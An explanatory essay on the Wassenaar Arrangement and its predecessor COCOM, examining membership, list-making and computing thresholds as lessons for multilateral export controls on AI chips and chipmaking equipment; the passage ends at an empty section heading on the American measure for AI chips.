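# The Wassenaar Arrangement as a Model and a Warning for Export Controls on AI Hardware

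## What the Wassenaar Arrangement is and what it replaced

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that decide together which weapons and sensitive civilian technologies each of them will subject to export controls. Its full title adds the words "on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods and Technologies". It is named after the suburb of The Hague where its founders reached agreement in December 1995. It began work in 1996 and is based in Vienna. The members, or participating states, include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, most of the rest of Europe and, from the start, Russia. China is not a member. The Arrangement replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a Cold War body through which the United States and its allies restricted what their firms could sell to communist countries.

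The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists include electronics and computers, which gives it some bearing on AI. AI hardware, meaning the advanced chips used to train and run AI models and the equipment and materials needed to make those chips, comes from firms in a small number of countries. A government that wants to limit where this hardware goes needs the other supplier states to hold to similar limits. Supplier states are those whose firms make the item or an input that is hard to replace. Governments have used Wassenaar to seek this kind of agreement for thirty years.

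### From a list entry to a licence

An export control requires a firm to get its government's permission, called an export licence, before it sends certain items abroad. Governments usually review these exports rather than ban them. A control list defines the items by technical thresholds. The Wassenaar Arrangement has two such lists. According to its secretariat, the Munitions List covers 22 categories of equipment specially designed for military use, and the other list contains more than 1,000 dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

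The Wassenaar Arrangement's shared control list has no legal effect of its own. Each participating state has to put changes to the list into its own law, and the dates differ from state to state, according to the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. In December 2025, for example, the states updated the entries for industrial lasers of the kind common in car plants and shipyards, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). That update alone changed nothing for laser makers. The European Commission aligned the EU's list with the 2025 decisions only in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

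Suppose a German firm then gets an order for one of these lasers from a factory outside the EU. Its staff compare the laser's specifications with the entry. If the laser falls below the thresholds, the firm can normally ship it without a licence. Otherwise, the firm applies for one, and German officials weigh the destination, the region's security situation, the laser's sensitivity, the buyer and the intended use. They then approve or refuse the application without a vote by other Wassenaar members.

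A German refusal achieves little, though, if a firm elsewhere will sell the factory an equally good laser. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), describes such a case. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American computer maker Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

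That is the basic reason supplier states form export control regimes, informal groups that agree on common lists and guidelines which each member applies through its own law. In *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), a panel of the US National Academies considered this reason decisive even for the United States at the height of its technological lead, because its allies made equally sophisticated goods and American controls could not make up for gaps in theirs. The economist Chad Bown (2023) likewise thinks present-day controls will work only if Washington fully engages its allies. A government will also find it easier to make its own firm give up a sale if it can be fairly sure that a foreign competitor won't make the sale instead.

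### COCOM, 1950 to 1994

American, British and French officials agreed on the outline of COCOM in secret talks and completed the framework with other European governments in November 1949. COCOM began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven participating states. By the end it had 17: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

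COCOM had no treaty or charter. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written understanding had ever existed and thought the members most likely had a gentlemen's agreement to follow the licensing rules they adopted unanimously. German officials told the researchers that COCOM would probably collapse if governments tried to formalise it, because national parliaments would then have to debate the embargo openly and the French, in particular, would not acknowledge it publicly.

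The members maintained three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most of their disputes were about the industrial list, which held the dual-use items. They embargoed some goods on that list, could sell others in limited quantities, and could sell the rest freely if they monitored the end use and reported the sale. By one estimate, the number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958 and later settled at around 150. European governments wanted the trade and pressed for a short list, while the United States pressed for a longer one at nearly every review.

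Unlike any later regime, COCOM controlled individual sales. A firm that wanted to ship an embargoed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. If that government favoured the sale, it took the case to Paris, where delegates from all the members met weekly to consider requests for exceptions and had to approve them unanimously. According to the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), an unclassified summary from the early 1980s that the agency released much later, the unanimity rule gave every member a veto over both licences and changes to the lists.

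The number of refusals is a poor measure of how much the veto mattered in practice. In 1977 the members handled 1,087 requests and turned down only 31, with the United States objecting in 30 of those 31 cases. But another 176 requests from that year were still pending and 44 had been withdrawn, and delay alone can lose the exporter a sale. Members could also approve a sale on conditions, such as the exporter substituting a less capable machine, and some governments never brought their awkward cases to Paris. French officials complained that a member lacking some product would block a rival's sale of it until its own industry had caught up. The National Academies panel heard similar suspicions about the United States and looked for evidence on its visits to Europe and Asia, but found none.

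No court or treaty obliged members to respect a veto, either. A government could invoke its national interest and license an export over the others' objections. A State Department official said this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. Members mostly respected one another's objections, a habit partly explained by the postwar aid that the United States had given its allies.

Unanimity worked less well for removing items from the lists. The National Academies panel accepted that every member should have to agree to add an item, but saw no good reason to require the same to remove one. A single objection could keep an outdated control in place, and governments that no longer believed in it would then enforce it half-heartedly. The panel recommended allowing removals without unanimous agreement.

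The same panel judged COCOM "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" overall. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) are more sceptical in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They argue that COCOM did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and that control regimes tend to grow over time in ways that weaken enforcement and tempt members to defect. The two verdicts are partly compatible, because the panel's standard was "denial or significant delay", and a committee can delay an adversary's access to a technology for years and still fail to prevent it.

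### The change of regime, 1993 to 1996

COCOM lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Its members concluded that a focus on East against West was "no longer the appropriate basis for export controls" (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Basic Documents*, 2015), and that they needed a way to deal with the spread of conventional weapons and dual-use technology more generally. Russia was by then a prospective partner. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to work on removing the obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology, and COCOM, an embargo committee aimed at Moscow, was an obvious obstacle. American officials were also concerned, as they explained in *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes*, that technology had spread to many more countries and the United States now had to persuade those other suppliers to support common restraints.

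On 16 November 1993, in The Hague, COCOM's 17 members agreed to terminate it and to set up a successor with the working title "New Forum". They confirmed the decision at a meeting in Wassenaar on 29 and 30 March 1994, and COCOM ceased to exist on 31 March. The successor was far from ready, so for more than two years the governments went on applying the old COCOM lists, each under its own law, without an international regime to coordinate them.

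Three working groups drafted the new arrangement, one on goals and rules, one on the lists and one on administration. Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, which had cooperated with COCOM from outside, joined the talks in 1994. Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia followed in September 1995, with Russia joining after negotiations over its terms of entry. The 28 states now taking part met again in Wassenaar on 18 and 19 December 1995. On the second day they agreed to establish the Arrangement and announced it with a declaration at the Peace Palace in The Hague.

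Argentina, South Korea and Romania joined at the first plenary meeting, in Vienna on 2 and 3 April 1996. Decisions required consensus, which the members could not reach on every issue, so they suspended the meeting. When it resumed on 11 and 12 July, with Bulgaria and Ukraine now taking part, the 33 founding states adopted the Initial Elements, which is still the Arrangement's basic document. The Arrangement gives September 1996 as the start of its operations, and the new lists and information exchange took effect on 1 November. Nine more states have joined since, most recently India in 2017.

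### What the members agreed to

The purpose of the Arrangement, as set out in its Initial Elements, is to prevent "destabilising accumulations", or build-ups of weapons that could upset a region's security, by promoting "transparency and greater responsibility" in transfers of arms and dual-use goods. Members undertake to ensure, through their national policies, that their exports do not contribute to such build-ups.

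The founders meant the Arrangement to complement the existing regimes for weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials, equipment and technology, and took over COCOM's atomic energy list. The Australia Group covers goods and know-how that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and other unmanned craft that could deliver such weapons, and the components of those craft.

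The Arrangement's break with COCOM is plainest in the clause of the Initial Elements under which it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". It also may not impede genuine civilian trade or a state's right to acquire the means of self-defence. The paragraph before that clause, however, provides for closer cooperation to keep arms and sensitive dual-use items from military users if the behaviour of a state becomes "a cause for serious concern" to the members. The founders named no such state and set no procedure for identifying one. The two paragraphs are compatible as long as the members broadly agree about which states are dangerous. If they disagree, and especially if the state that worries most of them is itself a member, it is hard to see what the provision for closer cooperation could achieve. Christopher Ford, who earlier ran non-proliferation policy at the US State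 Department, concludes in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) that the structures governments built after the Cold War to control advanced conventional weapons are no longer fit for purpose.

Each state has "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to permit an export. If two members receive identical orders for the laser described above, one can permit the export and the other can refuse it without either breaking a rule. Members notify one another of certain refusals, but a refusal by one does not bind the rest.

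The members make all joint decisions by consensus, including changes to the lists, the admission of new members and the annual budget, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. They normally take these decisions at an annual plenary meeting in December, after an Experts Group has done preparatory work on the lists and a General Working Group has done the same for policy. Their deliberations are confidential. A small secretariat in Vienna supports the meetings, but the Initial Elements give it no power to inspect exports or discipline a member.

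The secretariat describes the Arrangement's decisions as "politically binding". Because the Arrangement is not a treaty, a government that ignored a decision would break its word to the other governments but would not violate international law. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a reference page by NTI, a Washington non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, notes that no formal mechanism enforces compliance. The members' central promise is to control every item on the lists, but Russia and Ukraine state in a footnote that they view the dual-use list as a reference list for identifying goods that could help a country make or improve conventional weapons. The footnote also named France until 2009. The lists do, however, reach well beyond the membership. In *General Debate Statement*, György Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the secretariat, offered them to all countries as "a public good"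 on which to base their own controls.

| | COCOM (1950–1994) | Wassenaar Arrangement (since 1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named state |
| Membership | 17 states at its end: the United States and its allies | 42 states, including Russia |
| Say over others' exports | Any member could object to another's sale of an embargoed item | None; each state decides alone |
| Legal force | No treaty; a gentlemen's agreement | No treaty; a political commitment that each state carries out in its own law |

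Wassenaar's lack of legal force does not explain why it is looser than COCOM, although people often say it does. COCOM had no more legal force, and its members still submitted their exports to one another for approval for over forty years. They had a common adversary, which was not a member.

In 1996, Wassenaar's founders dropped COCOM's veto over individual exports, but members can still veto changes to the control lists. NTI's page states that Wassenaar, unlike COCOM, has no veto over revisions of the lists, but this conflicts with the Initial Elements, which require consensus for all decisions and include the lists as an appendix. A single member can therefore keep a new type of chip off the shared list, though it cannot stop any other member from requiring a licence for that chip under national law.

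## Choosing the members

The Initial Elements describe the Wassenaar Arrangement as open "on a global and non-discriminatory basis" to states that meet the agreed criteria. But every existing member must agree to admit a new state, so a single government can block a qualified candidate.

### How a state joins

Appendix 4 of the Initial Elements lists the criteria for admitting a new member. Members consider whether the candidate produces or exports arms or industrial equipment. Since December 2003 they have also considered whether it has taken the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its own controls. They look at its non-proliferation record, including its adherence to the other regimes' guidelines and to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its export controls should be "fully effective".

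The Arrangement's texts differ on how strict these tests are. In a summary agreed in 1998, the members wrote that a state "must" meet them. Appendix 4, the operative text, presents them only as factors to take into consideration, "inter alia", so members may weigh other things too, as the United States did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), Under Secretary of State Lynn Davis explained that the United States would insist that new members ban arms exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, none of which Appendix 4 names.

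Under guidelines from 2014, a candidate should submit a dossier describing the controlled goods it makes, the number of export licences it has issued in recent years, the destinations, and its role as a transit country. The dossier should also explain the candidate's laws, its penalties and how it will keep its national list up to date. Members then each decide on the merits, "at their discretion". Neither the guidelines nor the Initial Elements set a deadline or require an objector to give reasons. The Arrangement has no observer status for states that are waiting.

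India's entry in 2017 shows how flexible the criteria are. India has nuclear weapons and has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first treaty listed in Appendix 4, but it was still admitted, as the Indian newspaper Udayavani pointed out at the time. President Obama had announced American support for its membership in November 2010, according to NTI's page on the Wassenaar Arrangement, and by 2017 Russia, France and Germany also strongly supported it, as domain-b's *India admitted to arms control group Wassenaar Arrangement* reported. Earlier in 2017, India had revised its national control list, known as SCOMET, to meet Wassenaar's requirements. Japan and France were co-rapporteurs on the application, according to the Embassy of India in Tokyo's *India Joins the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017).

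On 7 December 2017, seven years after Obama's announcement, the plenary agreed to admit India. India became the 42nd participating state the next day, when its ambassador in Vienna completed an exchange of letters with the French chair (Wassenaar Arrangement, *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State, 8 Dec. 2017*, 2017).

China, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, rejected India's candidacy to join it in 2016 after long and tense negotiations, according to *Multilateral export controls* (Salazar Serantes, 2024). The Non-Proliferation Treaty matters more to a group that controls nuclear exports, so the two applications were not identical. Still, India now belongs to all three regimes that China is outside but not to the one that China is in, which is hard to explain by India's record alone.

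No state has joined Wassenaar since, partly because Russia has obstructed new members. At the December 2025 plenary, members reviewed the progress of current applications and announced no admissions.

### Why Russia is a founding member

Russia's arms sales to Iran held up its entry. In January 1994 the American and Russian foreign ministers said in a joint statement that Russia wished to join the planned regime. That spring, State Department officials announced that they would oppose its entry as long as it sold weapons to Iran. They had no objection in principle: "It's everybody's goal to have Russia in the regime," Davis told reporters, according to The Moscow Times' *Arms Sales Criticized*. By early 1995 the talks had stalled because the United States would not start the regime with Russia as a member, while other COCOM members insisted on including it, according to the Congressional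 Research Service.

Western governments had good reasons for wanting Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia was one of the world's largest arms exporters, and excluding it would have left a major supplier of conventional weapons outside the regime's rules. Many officials also expected membership to change a state's behaviour. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, export control regimes had a general policy of admitting states with problematic export histories in the hope that they would meet the other members' standards.

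Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin settled the matter in June 1995 with a confidential written agreement. Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran and to finish delivering existing orders by the end of 1999. In exchange, the United States supported Russia as a founding member. Russia also handed over a list of its pending deals, so that it could not later pass off a new sale as an old one. The list reportedly included battle tanks, a Kilo-class submarine, torpedoes and aerial bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*.

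Russia kept only part of this bargain. It missed the 1999 deadline, asked for an extension, and kept making deliveries after the United States refused. In October 2000 the State Department said that, to the best of its knowledge, Russia had signed no new contracts for advanced conventional arms in the previous five years. Congressional researchers estimated new Russian agreements with Iran between 1996 and 1999 at about $200 million. Anthony Cordesman, a defence analyst who had worked for Senator John McCain, considered the violations minor and of little military significance. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia formally withdrew from the pledge in November 2000, after the American press had published parts of the text.

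So the prospect of membership probably did lead Russia to show some restraint for about five years. But once Russia was a member, the other governments had lost their best source of leverage. They could not threaten expulsion, because the Initial Elements contain no rule for it. The pledge was also a bilateral promise to Washington, so breaking it did not breach the Wassenaar texts. Membership also gave Russia a say in how the Arrangement developed. In December 1999 the United States proposed, among other reforms, that no member should make a sale that another had refused, and Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the package.

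Russia also entered on lighter terms than most members, because of the footnote under which it and Ukraine treat the dual-use list as a reference only. The footnote almost certainly covers that list, because it describes "this list" as an aid to "the selection of dual-use goods", although its mark comes directly after the words "Munitions List".

That list contains computers, electronics and chipmaking equipment. In practice, the reservation seems to mean that Russia consults the list when deciding what to control but does not promise to control everything on it. France shared the reservation until 2009, so the footnote never reflected a purely East-West split.

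### A broad group or a like-minded one

Salazar Serantes, a Spanish diplomat who chaired the Wassenaar plenary in 2015, distinguishes three positions on who should belong to a control regime. Some governments want a restricted group of like-minded states. Others would admit all relevant suppliers and transhipment hubs, whatever their politics. China has promoted universal membership.

His example of the restricted model is the Australia Group, which Russia and China never joined. He considers it more efficient without them. But both countries can supply the listed chemicals and equipment to anyone, limited only by the chemical and biological weapons conventions. In the worst case, a parallel market develops that follows the outsiders' own guidelines.

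In principle, he writes, a regime should include all the relevant suppliers and hubs. Including them leaves fewer alternative sellers and gives the regime's decisions more weight with the states they affect. His experience makes him doubt that this works. He has attended more than 30 regime plenaries and reports that heads of delegation spend nearly half their time negotiating a two-page public statement, which ends up containing only what everyone can accept. If every supplier and hub took part, he expects the meetings would amplify the world's geopolitical quarrels.

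A like-minded group can also share more information. Wassenaar's members exchange information about risky buyers, and the suggested details include the companies and networks that acquire goods and the routes and methods they use. Each member's submissions go to all the others, including Russia. An American or Dutch official with intelligence about a smuggling network that serves the Russian army, or a country friendly to Russia, will presumably share it through another channel.

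Several American writers have concluded that like-minded countries should now do more on their own. Wolf and Weinstein, writing in the trade journal WorldECR, see an opportunity now that US allies have, for the first time since the Cold War, jointly changed their export control laws in response to a threat from an authoritarian major power. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests bringing back elements of COCOM to block technology transfers to Russia and China, because Russia has gained better access to Western technology under the inclusive approach. Ford similarly judges the post-Cold War structures unfit for purpose. Salazar Serantes, more cautiously, wants a coordination mechanism for like-minded suppliers, including the EU states, the United States, Japan and South Korea, that would sit alongside the four regimes.

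Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argue for keeping the broad regimes at the centre. In *How to Maintain Multilateral Cooperation on Export Controls in an Era of Geopolitical Competition* (2026), they point out that proposals for replacement bodies have gained little support. They also value that the regimes' lists single out no country and rest on shared security reasons. In their view, states that use controls to pursue purely strategic interests damage the legitimacy of export controls in general, including those that keep missile parts and nerve agent precursors off the market.

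Legitimacy matters as well as speed, because controls work only if non-members cooperate, for instance by stopping re-exports. Many governments in the Global South already regard the regimes as a suppliers' cartel. Salazar Serantes thinks the charge is unfair, and proposes winning over non-members by offering benefits, such as technology transfers and investment, to those that endorse a statement of principles.

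Much of this disagreement depends on what happens outside the group. According to Salazar Serantes, restricted membership is less of a problem where a treaty sets a minimum standard for everyone. Two such treaties support the Australia Group. Wassenaar has no equivalent treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 has a different scope, and neither the United States nor Russia is a party. No such treaty covers AI chips either. Without one, the harm from leaving a state out depends almost entirely on whether that state can supply the goods itself.

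### Who supplies AI hardware

Which countries an AI hardware regime needs as members depends on the stage of production. An American firm typically designs the processor. A contract manufacturer (foundry) then prints the circuits on silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. It uses dozens of other tools to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Finally, the processor is joined to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. The shares below are rounded industry estimates for 2025.

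| Stage | Leading suppliers | Home state in Wassenaar? |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | United States: Nvidia, with roughly 80% of the market | Yes |
| Lithography | Netherlands: ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, with optics from Zeiss in Germany | Yes |
| Other chipmaking tools | United States: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Japan: Tokyo Electron, with about 90% of the machines that coat and develop wafers | Yes |
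| Fabrication | Taiwan: TSMC, with about 70% of all contract chipmaking and about 90% of the most advanced | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea: SK Hynix and Samsung, with about 80% together. United States: Micron, with most of the rest | Yes |
| Materials | Japan: about 90% of the most advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. China: about 98% of raw gallium | Japan yes, China no |

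Most of the supply chain for AI chips lies within the Arrangement's member states, and five of them (the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) account for nearly all of that share. A few others make specialised contributions, such as Arm's processor designs in Britain and the research centre Imec in Belgium. Argentina, Latvia and Malta make nothing that a producer of AI chips would struggle to replace, but each has the same power as the United States to withhold consensus.

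Export controls need wide coverage because a chip can be re-exported from anywhere, but these states could apply the controls without being members. The EU bases its dual-use list on the regimes' lists, and that list binds all 27 member states, including Cyprus, the only one outside Wassenaar. Wassenaar's membership also leaves out the trading hubs that matter most for chips, namely Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

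Taiwan is the largest gap in the membership. None of the 42 members has formal diplomatic relations with it, the Initial Elements refer only to states, and Russia, which regards Taiwan as part of China, could block its admission in any case. Taiwan can still follow the lists, and it models its own dual-use list on the EU's. But its officials have no vote on the thresholds that TSMC's exports would meet and do not receive the members' confidential notifications. Anyone who wants Taiwan to adopt a new chip control has to arrange it with Taipei directly.

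### China, the supplier that is also the target

Wassenaar's founders left China out in 1996 because of its weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan, among other shortcomings, according to American officials cited by the Congressional Research Service. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and that same decade applied to the other three regimes, including Wassenaar. According to SIPRI's Bromley and Maletta, the applications stalled because members still had concerns about China's exports, and China's own interest then declined. The applications are still pending.

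The UN General Assembly adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that described export controls as "undue restrictions" on developing countries' access to peaceful technology. The 2022 resolution, which called for universal, negotiated and non-discriminatory agreements, passed by 88 votes to 54, with 31 abstentions. Russia and South Africa, both Wassenaar members, voted for it. Salazar Serantes observes that states often attack regimes they are outside and keep quiet about the ones they belong to. China's conduct fits that description fairly well. Maletta and Fei Su note in SIPRI's *China's Export Control Framework* (2026) that China takes an active part in revising the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists.

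China has also built its own export controls. The Export Control Law of 2020 and the dual-use regulations of 2024 brought its scattered lists together under the Ministry of Commerce and moved them closer to Wassenaar's. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China specialists, interprets this system as a response to what Beijing saw as the United States using economic interdependence as a weapon. The system closely resembles American law. Its rules cover products assembled abroad that contain controlled Chinese components, according to the University of Cologne's *China's Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2026).

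Beijing has used these powers mostly on materials, in which Maletta and Su say it has a de facto monopoly. In December 2024 it prohibited exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it extended controls on certain critical materials to re-exports from other countries, then suspended the measure for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi reached an agreement. In January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users. Gallium is used mainly in power, radio and optical components and much less in AI processors. But chipmaking machines also depend on rare earths, which China also dominates.

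Bromley and Maletta therefore suggest that members review China's pending applications. They concede that this is "highly challenging" at present, but think small steps might encourage China to drop controls that go beyond the agreed lists and, in time, to align its system with the regimes. Salazar Serantes does not make this proposal, though he too expects that supplier agreements will still have to include China and Russia.

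If China joined, it would gain a veto, and India's experience with the Nuclear Suppliers Group suggests that China would use it. Other members would have trouble checking what became of their exports, because Chinese companies need permission from the Ministry of Commerce to cooperate with foreign governments' inspections. Under the Initial Elements, members notify one another only about exports to non-participating states, so a member that refused to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese laboratory would no longer have to tell the others.

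These objections are strongest if the regime is meant to limit China's own access to AI hardware, as American chip controls have been. As a member, China would have to consent to measures directed at itself, and it would be unlikely to do so however much legitimacy its membership gave the regime. The case for admitting China is much stronger if the regime is meant to keep the hardware from terrorist groups, or from states that both Washington and Beijing distrust. Such a regime would be closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Governments would need to agree on the regime's purpose before they could sensibly decide whom to invite.

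## Agreeing on a list of controlled goods

Members of a control regime who agree on its purpose still have to agree on which goods it covers. They have to describe each item precisely enough for an exporter in Seoul and a customs officer in Rotterdam to reach the same conclusion about the same machine, and revise the description as the technology changes.

### How the lists are built

The Munitions List is simpler than the Dual-Use List. It covers goods designed for war, such as tanks and torpedoes. The Dual-Use List covers goods that civilians also buy, so it mostly uses technical performance to determine which ones are controlled. Its nine categories are special materials, materials processing, electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, sensors and lasers, navigation, marine equipment, and aerospace. AI hardware falls mainly under Category 3 (electronics), which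 includes chips and the machines that make them, and Category 4 (computers).

Each category has the same five groups, lettered A to E: finished equipment and components, testing and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Technology here means know-how, such as blueprints and process recipes. American and European law use codes based on this layout. Code 3B001, for example, covers machines for making semiconductors, and 4A003 covers digital computers.

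The Dual-Use List also has two annexes, the Sensitive List and, within it, the Very Sensitive List. Members report more to one another about items in the annexes and promise "extreme vigilance" over the very sensitive ones. They can still export these items. The United States, for example, lets exporters ship certain Sensitive List items under licence exceptions, but has committed to sharing information about what goes to non-members, according to an American government page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*.

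### What qualifies an item

The members' criteria for selecting items date from 1994, before the Arrangement existed, and were last amended in 2005. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018), a dual-use item should be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members also consider whether non-members can supply the item, whether governments can specify it clearly and objectively and control its export effectively, and whether another regime already covers it. The tests for the annexes are stricter. An item on the Sensitive List should relate directly to advanced conventional military capabilities, and "general commercially applied materials or components" should stay off that list.

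A footnote ties "military capabilities" to the Munitions List. A government that proposed an entry for AI chips would therefore have to argue that the chips help a country build or improve conventional weapons. It could make that case, since armed forces use AI for targeting and analysing images. But some other reasons for controlling AI chips, such as the risk that developers lose control of an AI system, fit the criteria poorly. A member that disliked the proposal for commercial or political reasons could cite this poor fit and sound reasonable.

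Foreign availability would also make it harder to agree on an entry for AI chips, because the leading foundries are in Taiwan, which is outside the Arrangement, and Chinese firms such as Huawei sell less capable processors. Taiwan's own export controls partly address this problem, but China's chips would remain a reason not to add the entry, and a stronger one as they improve.

Members have already dropped one type of chipmaking machine for this reason. In December 2015 they removed a class of plasma etching equipment, which carves circuit patterns into silicon wafers, from the shared list. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), published by the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, attributes the removal to a "foreign availability determination". Earlier in 2015 the bureau had found that a Chinese firm, AMEC,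 made comparable machines, so the control was costing American toolmakers sales without denying China much. By 2023 the United States was again controlling some advanced etching tools, this time under its own rules. It would have needed every member's consent to put them back on the shared list.

Other entries have outlived their purpose. The 1996 list covered technical data on four manufacturing processes, and members left the wording unchanged until they removed the entry in December 2021. By then, makers of golf clubs and cars were using the processes routinely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

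### From a national draft to national law

To change the lists, a member government drafts new wording, often with advice from industry, and submits it to the other members. National specialists in the Experts Group then examine the proposals at several meetings a year, usually in Vienna, before the December plenary, as the American law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’* explains.

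The members made one important change quickly, in about eight months. In 2004 the US Departments of Defense and Energy assessed the formula that governments used to rate computers for export, and American officials concluded that it no longer worked. The United States proposed a new formula and threshold at a Wassenaar meeting in April 2005, and the plenary agreed to them that December. They entered American law about four months later, on 24 April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

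Putting a change into national law often takes longer than that. The new computer thresholds that members agreed on in December 2000 and December 2021 each took about 15 months to enter American law. A 1997 statute adds to the delay by requiring the president to report to Congress 60 days before raising the threshold for certain destinations. The December 2009 plenary raised the threshold, but the report went to Congress only in February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

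The EU is also slow. The European Commission adopted its version of the December 2024 list on 8 September 2025 and published it on 14 November, and it took effect the next day, according to its *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025). Less than three weeks later, Wassenaar members agreed on the next list. Exporters in different Wassenaar countries therefore work from different editions for most of any year.

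A government can move faster when it considers an item urgent. In August 2022 the United States put four of the December 2021 decisions into force, about six months before the rest. One of them covered software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure that chipmakers were adopting for their most advanced processors. So the Arrangement's members were able to agree on controls that matter for AI hardware, at least before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

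Changing a number in an existing entry is usually easier than adding a technology. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that adding a technology takes up to three years. It does not specify whether that includes national implementation after the plenary's decision. Russia has also vetoed several proposed additions, according to SIPRI.

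### How a computer threshold ages

The 2005 formula calculates adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). An exporter first determines how many trillion 64-bit floating-point operations each processor can perform per second. These are calculations on long, precise numbers, such as those used in scientific simulations. The exporter multiplies each processor's figure by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, or by 0.3 if it is not, and adds up the results. A computer whose non-vector processors together perform 100 trillion such operations per second has an APP of 30 WT.

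American officials chose the first threshold, 0.75 WT, after looking at which computers their weapons and energy laboratories used and which ones other countries could already build. Chinese engineers had linked ordinary processors into clusters that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, and the officials saw little point in controlling such machines.

Members then had to keep raising the number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) attributes that year's increase to processors with more cores that could each do more calculations. The table shows five of the revisions. The first is in an older unit, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and its figures come from the Federal Register (2002), the US government's official journal.

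| Plenary | Old threshold | New threshold | In American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS | March 2002 |
| December 2005 | Older formula | 0.75 WT | April 2006 |
| December 2013 | 3 WT | 8 WT | August 2014 |
| December 2015 | 8 WT | 12.5 WT | September 2016 |
| December 2021 | 29 WT | 70 WT | March 2023 |

Between 2005 and 2021 the threshold rose 93-fold, doubling about every two and a half years. By 2021 large commercial servers were approaching 29 WT, and banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more of them. Members expected a threshold of 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth". The Bureau of Industry and Security predicted that the increase would not change the number of licence applications, because it only kept pace with the technology.

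In effect, the members control the top of the computer market at any given time and release everything below it. This spares exporters pointless paperwork. But a computer powerful enough to help design a weapon remains just as useful for that purpose when faster ones appear, and the same would be true of AI chips. A threshold that rises with the market suits governments that want to keep rivals some distance behind the frontier, but not those that want to keep a fixed amount of computing power out of someone's hands, because each increase lets exporters sell more powerful chips.

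The unit of measurement can become outdated, and so can the threshold. The formula used before 2005 also counted calculations on short numbers, those with fewer bits. Cheap processors had become good at these calculations because sound and video rely on them, and counting them overstated a machine's scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. The members therefore switched to a measure that excludes them.

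AI developers later came to depend on those short calculations, because they can train and run models with 16-bit, 8-bit or even shorter numbers. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, which came out in 2025, is one of the most powerful AI servers on the market. It performs about 18,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but only about 10 trillion 64-bit ones. Even with the higher weighting, its APP is 9 WT, far below the 70 WT threshold of 2021. A threshold low enough to catch this server would also catch many ordinary business machines.

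### The American measure for AI chips

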